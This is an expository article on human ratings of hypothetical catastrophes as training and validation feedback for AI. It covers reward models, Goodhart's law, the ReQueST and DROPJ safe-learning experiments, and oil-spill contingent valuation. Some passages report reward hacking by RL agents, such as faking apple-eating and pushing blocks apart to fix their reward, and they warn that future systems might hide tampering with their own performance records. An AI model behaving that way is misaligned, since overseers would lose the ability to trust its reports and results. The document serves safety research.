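# Human Judgment of Hypothetical Catastrophes as Feedback for AI

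## Why people are asked to judge disasters that have not happened

Human judgment of hypothetical catastrophes is a kind of feedback for artificial intelligence (AI). People read or watch a description of a disaster that has not occurred and rate it, and developers use the ratings to train an AI system or to decide whether it is safe to release. Developers ask for these ratings because trial and error fails when one mistake does permanent damage. The task is demanding because raters judge a described outcome, which they know only from words, pictures or a simulation, and their rating has to substitute for the judgment of someone who knows an experienced outcome, which happened to them or in front of them.

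### How human ratings train an AI system

Chatbots learn much of their behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces behavior, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward behavior that earned more. Having people assign every reward would be costly and slow, and people are inconsistent, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, then scores the AI system's behavior to guide its training. Anthropic still uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

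The standard link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B) / β))

Here r is the worth of a response and β is the noise in people's choices. With β = 1, raters pick A over B 88% of the time if A is worth 2 points more, and 99.995% of the time if it is worth 10 points more. A gap of 10 therefore produces almost the same choices as a gap of 10,000. In the case of disasters, this means that a rater who prefers a polite refusal to a recipe for nerve gas tells us which is better but very little about how much better, unless raters also compare responses that fall between the two.

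Ratings are also used for validation, which means checking a system, before anyone relies on it, against evidence that played no part in its training. The evidence has to be separate because a model can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, generated 100,000 artificial comparisons and set aside a tenth of them to test their reward models. Such a test shows only whether a reward model agrees with ratings it has not learned from. If all the raters underrate the same danger, the held-out ratings contain the same mistake, and a reward model that repeats it will pass.

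For everyday tasks, somebody can look up the right answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* for 3,957 hard items relevant to safety, such as spotting a deceptive answer or an unsafe plan. Committees of three human raters were right 62.5% of the time, slightly less often than an AI model at 65.3%. The researchers could measure this only because they chose items with reliable reference answers, which do not exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

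### Why trial and error cannot supply the evidence

When an outcome is irreversible, nobody can try it, learn from it and try again. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error as well as an attack on a power grid. They observe that nearly all machine learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try everything and make up for its mistakes later.

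Without the assumption, even a tiny problem becomes unsolvable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent has two possible actions. One gives high reward forever and the other gives low reward forever. The agent can learn which is which only by taking one, and it cannot then switch. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the agent has no information to base its choice on.

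Validation has the same problem. There are no known engineered pandemics to use as test cases. Running a system for a while without a catastrophe is weak evidence that it is safe, because an observer can see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) mentions an American aviation rule under which failures that prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 aircraft-years. That rate is too low to confirm by flying aircraft and waiting for failures.

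The remaining options are prior knowledge, simulation and human judgment. Prior knowledge can be a rule that someone gives the system in advance, such as a list of forbidden actions. This works for disasters that someone already understands well enough to write the rule.

An agent can crash in a simulation without doing real harm, and it will. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that a standard agent of the time made on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, during its training. But a simulator does not come with labels for what counts as a disaster. In the Atari experiments of *Trial without Error* (2017), the researchers chose the definitions themselves. In Pong, for example, they counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle went near the bottom of the screen. A simulator also contains only what its builders put in, and Plaut and colleagues argue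 that a sufficiently general agent will eventually encounter something new.

Their solution is to let the agent ask a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. This guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so it is only as good as the mentor's judgment. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which a user labels simulated behavior before the agent acts in the world. Both methods require a person to recognize a disaster without having seen it happen.

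### The four judgments

"Human judgment" is a loose label for several tasks. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of risk analysis, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Their answer takes the form of a table with a scenario, a probability and a measure of damage in every row. When the person who rates a scenario did not write it, another task comes in between, which is to understand the description. So a person, or a group of people, must do four things:

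- list what could go wrong;
- understand each description;
- judge its probability;
- judge its severity, meaning how bad the outcome would be if it came about.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The researchers supplied 24 risk categories, which earlier work had distilled from 1,725 documented risks, so the experts did not list the risks themselves. Their understanding of what they were rating was uneven. The researchers concede that experts may have pictured different causal routes to the same level of harm, and several experts who rated risks to the welfare of AI systems reported that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question itself.

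The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continue. Saeri and colleagues present these figures as summaries of expert belief, which is right because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to check them against. The highest severity rating, 5 ("catastrophic"), started at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so an event that killed two million people would get the same rating as one that killed everybody.

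People make different errors when judging probability and severity. The availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, distorts estimates of probability. Scope insensitivity, the tendency of ratings to change little when the harm changes a lot, distorts judgments of severity. Researchers have not settled how far expert opinion can make up for missing records, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the proper use and limits of expert judgment among the underexplored questions.

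### What a missing scenario does to the estimate

The simplest way to combine the answers is to multiply and add. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives this as an often-used definition: risk is the probability of an undesired event times its consequences. For a list of N scenarios,

estimated harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

where p is the probability of a scenario and x its severity. An unlisted scenario, a way for things to go wrong that nobody wrote down, has no term in the sum and therefore counts as zero.

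Kaplan and Garrick objected to this formula because it equates a rare, enormous loss with a frequent, small one. They wanted decision-makers to see the whole curve of possible damage. Their objection is fair, but a reward model outputs a single score, so in AI training someone or something still has to reduce the curve to one number.

Suppose a company wants to estimate the harm from letting an AI system run a chemical plant for a year. Its engineers list a small leak, with a 1% chance and a harm of 100 in some agreed unit, and a tank explosion, with a 0.1% chance and a harm of 10,000. The estimate is 1 + 10 = 11. Nobody has thought of a gas release during maintenance, which has a 0.5% chance and also a harm of 10,000.

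| Accident | Chance | Harm | Chance × harm | The same if the rater compresses 10,000 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 1% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Tank explosion | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.3 |
| **Estimate from the list** | | | **11** | **1.3** |
| Gas release (unlisted) | 0.5% | 10,000 | 50 | 1.5 |
| **Total with nothing missing** | | | **61** | **2.8** |

The true total is 61, so the estimate of 11 misses 82% of the harm. If the rater also feels that 10,000 is only about three times as bad as 100, and writes 300, the estimate falls to 1.3. Compressing severity this way also reverses the order of the two listed accidents. The explosion accounts for ten times as much expected harm as the leak, but now appears to account for less than a third as much. Even with all three accidents on the list, a rater who compresses severity arrives at only 2.8.

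Critics of early nuclear risk studies objected that the studies left out scenarios. In a talk published by IAPSAM, an association for probabilistic safety assessment, Garrick said this criticism stands out over all others. Kaplan and Garrick had two replies. First, the list of scenarios is incomplete for every option, including doing nothing, so incompleteness alone cannot count against any one of them. Second, an analyst can add a row called "other" and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet.

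The "other" row is an improvement on zero, but it helps less with new technology than with old because a short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. Even a danger with a 3% chance of striking each year would have about a one in twenty chance of not striking in a hundred years. The row also needs a severity, and raters cannot judge how bad an outcome would be without a description of it. The reply about other options is sound, but it helps less when the choice is between a familiar plant and a kind of system that nobody has run before.

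### Why optimization makes small errors matter

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for when people or machines make it their target and optimize it hard. Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed" on them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark in discussing how to give machines the right goals.

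A survey does not optimize a system against the judgments it collects, but training does, and this can make a rare error much more harmful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A system gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time, so the average quality is 0.74. A slightly faulty reward model scores these answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so a sample of the system's answers would show it going wrong on only about one in fifty. Training the system to get the highest score makes it give the bad answer every time, and quality drops to 0.4 even though the reward model is no less accurate than before.

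Similarly, a shortcut at the chemical plant might raise the chance of an explosion by one percentage point. The expected harm is 100, but a system that learned the compressed severity will estimate it at 3 and take the shortcut for any benefit above 3. If the shortcut makes the unlisted gas release more likely, the system will count that harm as zero.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect. Because human ratings are expensive, they let a large reward model play the part of the human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized against the small ones. The score from the large model first rose and then fell. When the system generated many answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the true score followed the curve

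R = d(α − βd)

where d grows with the distance between the system's behavior and its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and further optimization makes things worse.

More ratings push the peak outward, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain therefore takes roughly the fourth power of the original number, or a trillion comparisons instead of a thousand. Their model treats the worth of each response as independent of the others, so a response that appears in no comparison, like the unlisted scenario, keeps an average expected worth however bad it actually is.

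How dangerous this is depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top-scoring options. Badly underrating a catastrophe, or leaving it out, looks more like an extreme error than everyday noise.

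Most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not want, have been benign, and developers could usually fix the objective afterwards (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). But the same paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective tends toward catastrophic outcomes, and that limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids them. If such an outcome is irreversible, developers may not get a chance to fix the objective.

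The ten cases below test how well people list, understand and rate catastrophes and other outcomes they know only from a description, where their answers can be compared with later events or with the answers of people who have direct experience. The cases also test whether a simulation, a forecasting record or a view of the consequences makes such judgments good enough to train or validate an AI system.

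## Training an agent on simulated accidents: the ReQueST method

In ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2019, a user labels simulated behavior. It was an early and unusually direct attempt to train an AI system on people's judgments of harm that has not happened. Newer methods do this more efficiently, and ReQueST is now part of the field's history, but it is still a good example of what this kind of training requires of the person giving the labels.

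### How the algorithm works

The agent starts out knowing neither how its environment works nor which states are unsafe. The user knows what is unsafe, but the user's time is expensive. The algorithm then goes through six steps:

1. Record an agent acting in the environment, and train an environment model on the recordings. Given a state and an action, this model predicts the next state.
2. Use the environment model to synthesize trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that never took place.
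3. Show them to the user, who labels each step good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train a reward model on all the labels so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
6. Deploy an agent that plans with both models. It simulates many courses of action, begins the one with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again.

The reward model is an ensemble, here four neural networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random settings. Where labels are plentiful the four tend to agree, and where labels are scarce they tend to disagree, so their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. The ensemble's average output is a probability for each label, and the predicted reward of a step is

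r = p_good × R_good + p_neutral × R_neutral + p_unsafe × R_unsafe

The user supplies the labels, but the researchers chose the three R values. In a navigation task, they used 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. In a racing game, they used 10, 0 and −1 so that the car would not drive too cautiously. A step that is equally likely to be good or unsafe has an expected reward of −4.5 in the navigation task and +4.5 in the race, so the racing agent prefers this gamble to a safe, neutral step and the navigating agent does not. ReQueST therefore asks people whether an outcome is harmful, but not how severe the harm is. This hardly matters when a simulated car leaves the road, but real accidents differ greatly in severity, and somebody would have to assign values to those differences.

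### Choosing which accidents to show

Most moments of ordinary behavior look alike, and labeling them teaches the reward model little. Reddy and colleagues explain this with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless someone diverts it toward one. If every training example has an empty track or a train already heading for the smaller group, a user who wants to save the most lives and a user who refuses to divert harm onto anyone will give identical labels. Their labels differ only in a rarer case, where the train is heading for the larger group and there are a few people on the other track.

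ReQueST searches for informative cases in four ways.

| The query maximizes | Purpose | What it produced in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Settle cases the reward model is unsure about | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Expose bad behavior that the reward model scores as good | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
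| The negative of predicted reward | Collect examples of danger, which ordinary driving rarely provides | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from earlier queries | Cover more kinds of behavior | The car stands still |

The high-reward queries exposed a case of reward hacking in the navigation task. The first demonstrations led up and to the right toward a goal, and the reward model extrapolated high reward to positions past the goal in the same direction. The queries therefore appeared in the far corner, and the user labeled them neutral, which corrected the error before the agent moved. In the racing game, leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most.

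A search of this kind can easily produce nonsense, so ReQueST adds a term for realism. It looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is one of the four quantities in the table, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the environment model, and λ sets how much realism counts. With λ = 0, a query may make no sense to the user or show a situation that the agent will never meet. At the other extreme, which the researchers write as λ = ∞, every state must follow from the previous one as the environment model predicts, and the search may never reach an interesting danger.

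The best value of λ depended on the task. In the navigation task, each query was a single step from a fixed corner. A realistic step covered at most a hundredth of the map's width, so realistic queries could not reach a trap on the far side, and the method needed λ = 0 to succeed. In the racing game, where the user had to interpret images, λ = ∞ worked best. In a third task, recognizing handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best.

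This trade-off is especially difficult for catastrophes, because a disaster that is missing from the recordings will usually get a low probability from the environment model, however likely it really is. With λ = 1, a trajectory that the model considers a million times less likely than another loses about 14 points, since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. A high λ therefore makes the method less likely to ask about the events that people most need to judge, but lowering it produces questions that people may not understand.

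### The 2019 results

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In the two tasks with a moving agent, a program looked up the true reward and gave the correct label every time.

ReQueST's advantage was clearest in the navigation task, where the agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Baseline agents learned from labels on trajectories they had actually traveled, none of which reached the trap. Their reward models recognized none of the unsafe states, and the agents got caught in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's reward model recognized all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one.

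This success came under very favorable conditions. The users made no mistakes, and the researchers had written the environment model for this task by hand, so the experiment tested neither human judgment nor a learned simulator. When the agent started in the same place in the test as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse, so imagined experience was no better for training than real experience where the agent could get it.

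Step 1 can also cause accidents, because the agent in these experiments gathered its recordings by acting at random. Reddy and colleagues suggest using recordings of careful experts or of past failures instead.

### The 2022 test with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. Their agent explored a three-dimensional arena in first person and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

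Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere and not to fall. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 recordings for the environment model. Judging the short simulated clips took only 10 person-hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 showed behavior that the first reward model scored especially high or low.

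| Agent in the arena with a cliff edge | Apples eaten, of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3 | More than 900 before it learned to avoid the edge, even in the best case |
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts during training |
| Random actions | 1 | In about half of the episodes |

All the unsafe acts during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. More careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero.

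Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the procedure after deleting every recording that contained an unsafe state. The new environment model, which generated the contractors' new clips, had therefore never been trained on a fall. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. This is the most encouraging result for learning about disasters without examples of them. It worked because the contractors could see the edge and knew what lay beyond it, so they gave the lowest rating to any agent that came too close.

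In the second version of the arena, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, and touching them counted as unsafe. The standard agent mostly ignored the apples and pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task, although it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

Several details limit what the experiment shows about human judgment. The contractors' written instructions identified the edge or the red blocks as dangerous, so they did not have to work that out themselves. They also had to give a zero, the same rating as for a harmless view of a wall, to any clip too blurry to follow, so a danger that nobody could make out was recorded in the training data as harmless. Blur was common, with apples flickering in and out of view and long simulations sometimes turning into a jumble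 of colors.

Again, it was mostly the researchers who set the size of harms relative to benefits. The ratings ran from −1 to 1, and the researchers programmed in a bonus of 100 for eating an apple because, from the ratings alone, the agent would have learned to stand next to an apple. Eating one was worth a hundred times the penalty for a moment at the edge. The agent also learned to earn the bonus without eating, by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

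Validating the reward model was also difficult, because its error on held-out ratings was a rather poor guide to how well the agent would perform. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they admit is impossible where accidents are real. Their environment models were not accurate enough to be used for these tests instead.

### Whether people recognize danger on sight

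Rahtz and colleagues say their method assumes only that a human can recognize when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading toward one. People can recognize the danger of a cliff edge on a screen, but for various reasons they can't recognize many serious harms this way.

Some harms happen without warning. If a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, the scene looks safe until the grip opens, so people have no "near the edge" state to label. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practicing with plastic cups and hoping that what the robot learns carries over to porcelain. That is reasonable for cups, but it requires a harmless version of the accident that behaves like the harmful one.

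Other harms take longer to appear than a clip lasts. The arena's 900-step episodes last about 15 seconds, so a contractor who rated a 50-step clip saw less than a second of action. Reddy and colleagues note that users may be unable to evaluate the results of some tasks, such as sequential drug treatments and managing a public transit system. A longer clip would help only if the simulator stayed accurate for the months that a side effect takes to appear. A later method, RLHS, addresses the delay by simulating the consequences before collecting a rating.

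Harm can also be invisible. The red blocks made tampering easy to see because the researchers had represented the agent's reward channel as an object on the floor. If an AI system altered its own performance records, no such object would appear on a screen. Rahtz and colleagues expect that people can recognize harm in most practical tasks at the time of writing, but they warn that future systems may tamper in ways that are harmful precisely because people cannot recognize them.

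The last difficulty is that raters can only judge events the simulator can produce. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that had no model of a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. Any human would have recognized this as a disaster, but a simulator without trapped pedestrians generates no clip of one, so no rater can object and the scenario stays unlisted.

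### Asking a mentor instead

Plaut and colleagues' agents ask a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The mentor has to know what to do in a real situation, before anything has gone wrong, and show the agent, whereas a ReQueST user has to say whether an imagined scene is dangerous.

In this model, the agent's payoff in each round is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of all payoffs is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only which action the mentor takes.

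To ask less often over time, the agent must apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is nearly safe when the situations are similar:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, m(x) is the mentor's action in the current situation x, and m(x′) is the action the mentor chose in an earlier situation x′. The constant L limits how quickly the earlier action can become less safe as the current situation differs more from the earlier one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry about the same risk of cancer, other things being equal. When no earlier situation is close enough to the current one, the agent asks the mentor again.

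Similarity alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The right action may switch back and forth between neighboring regions, so an answer in one region doesn't help the agent choose in the next. The positive guarantee requires the mentor's behavior to be simple enough to learn from examples.

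It can also require a lot of help. In the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the guaranteed limit on the number of questions over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, ignoring constants, the limit is more than 500,000 questions. The agent may need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

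For every situation the agent brings, the mentor has to know an action that is almost always safe, but does not have to estimate probabilities, rate severity or list what could go wrong. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid an application if no such person exists for it. A surgeon who supervises an AI surgeon can plausibly meet this standard, because surgeons have long experience of which actions end badly. Nobody has that experience with a system that does something new and irreversible, so its mentor would have to rely on imagination, as the ReQueST user does.

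### Imagined accidents in 2025 and 2026

Simulators have improved a lot since 2022, and researchers now use them for validation as well as training. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and had a video model predict what the robot would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The researchers then rebuilt the scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. They could run this check only because props could replace the person at risk, which isn't possible for most large catastrophes.

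Bhamidipaty and colleagues use human judgment to repair the simulator. They point out that ordinary preferences can make a faulty simulator more harmful. Suppose one clip shows an agent reaching the goal of a simulated maze in three steps by passing through a wall, and another shows an agent taking seven steps along the corridors. A person asked which performance is better may choose the first, and the agent will learn to rely on the error. If asked which clip is more realistic, the same person will choose the second, and the answer can be used to correct the simulator.

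So far a program has supplied these answers in place of people. Learning an environment from comparisons alone took about a million of them to match the results of training on 1,000 recorded steps. Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons. In a ten-by-ten maze, 1,600 comparisons on the steps where the model was least certain raised its accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim only to correct obvious errors, such as objects passing through walls, and explicitly exclude subtler physics, such as the movement of fluids. A rater could therefore correct a simulated chemical plant in which workers walk through tanks, but probably not one in which escaping gas spreads too slowly.

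In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested DROPJ, the closest successor to ReQueST, with real users on the racing game. ReQueST took more than three minutes to synthesize each 50-step query, for a total of about four hours of waiting for its best model. With DROPJ, a person plays the game inside the learned simulator for five minutes and drives off the road on purpose. The program cuts these drives into clips and shows them in pairs. The user says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. About 66 minutes of answers were enough to train the best agent.

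DROPJ trained without any unsafe driving outside the simulator, whereas a standard agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. DROPJ's figure excludes the 600 recorded games used to build the environment model, some of which included deliberate unsafe driving. For real vehicles, Kazantzidis and colleagues propose using recordings of past failures or controlled accidents, such as a gentle stop against a foam barrier. Both options still rely on accidents that actually happen, though older or milder ones.

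They also tested how many wrong answers the method could tolerate. When they scrambled 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car stayed on the road almost as well as before. For pairs that contained an unsafe clip, the method tolerated error rates of up to 10% but broke down above 15%. These errors were random, whereas a danger that every user overlooks would produce a wrong answer each time it appeared.

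Some of what the reward model learned about danger was specific to how this game looks. The car still drove adequately when the researchers changed the color of either the road or the grass, but it drove much worse when they changed both.

DROPJ gives safety more weight than ReQueST did, but in both methods the designers decide how bad each harm is. In DROPJ, a preference between two safe clips counts as a label of 0.75, and a preference for a safe clip over an unsafe one counts as 1. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points between the clips' scores. A label of 1 corresponds to no finite gap, so training pushes the unsafe clip's score down as far as it can. If both clips are unsafe, the program records a tie, so a wheel on the grass counts the same as a spin off the track. A harder version of the game adds potholes and other cars, and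 the designers rank a collision as worse than a pothole and a pothole as worse than grass. They set these weights themselves, without asking users how many potholes would be as bad as one collision.

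## Valuing oil spills from a description

Unlike the designers of DROPJ, environmental economists have long asked the public how bad different harms are, and they ask for the answer in money. In their method, contingent valuation, researchers describe a harm and a plan to prevent it, then ask people how much they would pay for the plan, or whether they would vote for it at a stated cost. By 2012, researchers had done thousands of these studies in more than 130 countries (Carson, 2012, *Contingent Valuation*).

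The method is most disputed when it is used to value places that people care about but will never visit. A family in Ohio may want Alaska's sea otters to survive, but nothing the family buys shows how much. Economists call this kind of value passive use value. Researchers have no market price to check the answers against, so they look for signs that the answers make sense. The most basic sign is that people are willing to pay more to prevent a greater harm. Failure to do so, called scope insensitivity, became the central charge against contingent valuation after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska in 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil.

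### The bird study

After the spill, Exxon paid a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method. In the team's best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), respondents were told about migratory waterfowl that died after landing in waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States, and about a proposed rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for the nets.

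In spring 1991, 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area filled in the questionnaire. Each randomly received one of three versions that differed only in how many birds the nets would save. The researchers then excluded 29% of the answers. Most of these gave no number or were "protest" zeros from people who rejected the question, for example because they thought the oil companies should pay. The rest were extreme amounts.

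| Birds saved per year | Share of the flyway's birds, as described | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | About 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Desvousges had expected the method to pass such a simple test. The amounts varied so much from person to person that the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of the number of birds. A rough 95% interval for the increase from the smallest version to the largest is −$21 to +$37. But even a $37 increase would be less than 50% more for a hundred times as many birds.

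Desvousges and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,607 other shoppers, who valued a plan for dealing with oil spills. They offered no more for a plan that covered all spills than for one that covered only spills under 50,000 gallons. The form of the question mattered much more. Of the people asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those asked to name their own figure wrote $1,000 or more.

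The pretests also showed that people can easily value something other than what the researcher intends. Several participants worried that children might fall into the ponds and answered with that danger in mind, so the final version specified that the ponds were in remote areas.

### The Exxon Valdez survey

The State of Alaska funded a much more careful survey to support its case against Exxon. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes 18 months of preparation, with focus groups, trial interviews and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random national sample at home. About 75% of eligible households took part, giving 1,043 respondents.

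Interviewers spent almost half of the 40-minute interview explaining the spill and the plan. They showed maps and photographs, and said that searchers had found 22,600 dead birds, that the true toll was between 75,000 and 150,000, and that no species was in danger of extinction. They showed no pictures of oiled birds because the researchers preferred choices that would lower the estimate. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through Prince William Sound to prevent another such spill over the next ten years.

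Each respondent said whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120. A follow-up question at a higher or lower price narrowed down the most each person would pay.

The median household would pay about $30. The researchers multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, which they presented as a lower bound. The mean is higher because a minority would pay a lot, and using it gives $4.87 billion or $7.19 billion, depending on the statistical model. The highest total is more than two and a half times the lowest, though all three come from the same answers.

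Carson, who led the study, writes that the parties settled for about $3 billion after Exxon saw the results. That figure includes $1 billion in damages and restitution and more than $2 billion that Exxon spent on response and restoration, only some of which would have counted toward its liability in court. Its closeness to the survey's $2.8 billion estimate is therefore little evidence of the survey's accuracy. But the survey did show that counting passive use can greatly increase the estimate of damages, since economists who worked for Exxon valued the lost recreation in Prince William Sound at only $4 million.

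The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to examine the method. In 1993 the panel concluded that a well-conducted survey could be a starting point for assessing damages in court. Its recommendations largely followed the Alaska survey, but it made one major addition, which was that researchers should describe a smaller version of a good to one group and a larger version to another, and check that the larger one gets the higher value. According to Desvousges, the bird study figured prominently in this recommendation.

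The Alaska survey contained no such test. People who expected a second spill to be worse than the first were willing to pay more, and Carson and colleagues offer this as suggestive evidence that people respond to scope. The evidence is weak because respondents supplied these expectations themselves, and someone who cares a great deal about Alaska may both expect a worse spill and be willing to pay more.

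### Attitudes or values

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had argued since the mid-1980s that people in these surveys express an ideology rather than an economic value. In his best-known example, Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to save the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small region's. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch later described such answers as payment for "moral satisfaction". The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman made the related argument that respondents give similar amounts for one lake and for five because they have no preferences about the particular good and do not think about their budgets. If these critics are right, a respondent who answers $80 is saying something like "I strongly disapprove of birds dying in oil", and a better questionnaire would only get a clearer statement of the same attitude.

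In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) replied that the critics had generalized from a few poor surveys. He listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups put significantly different values on goods of different scope. Nineteen of them valued goods with substantial passive use. In two large in-person surveys, on DDT off the coast of Los Angeles and on a conservation zone in Australia, people were willing to pay almost twice as much for the larger good. Carson also read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that people would pay about 50% more for all of Ontario's lakes, rather than "slightly" more.

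Carson blamed the failures on small samples, unclear descriptions, doubts about whether the government would deliver the larger plan, and interviews by telephone or in malls, where people give the questions little attention. In the bird study, he objected to the percentages. Someone who reads "less than 1%" or "about 2%" may reasonably conclude that the bird population is safe, and he suspected that many professional ecologists would answer the same way. Carson reported that Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a similar setting with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, and found a sizeable difference in payments.

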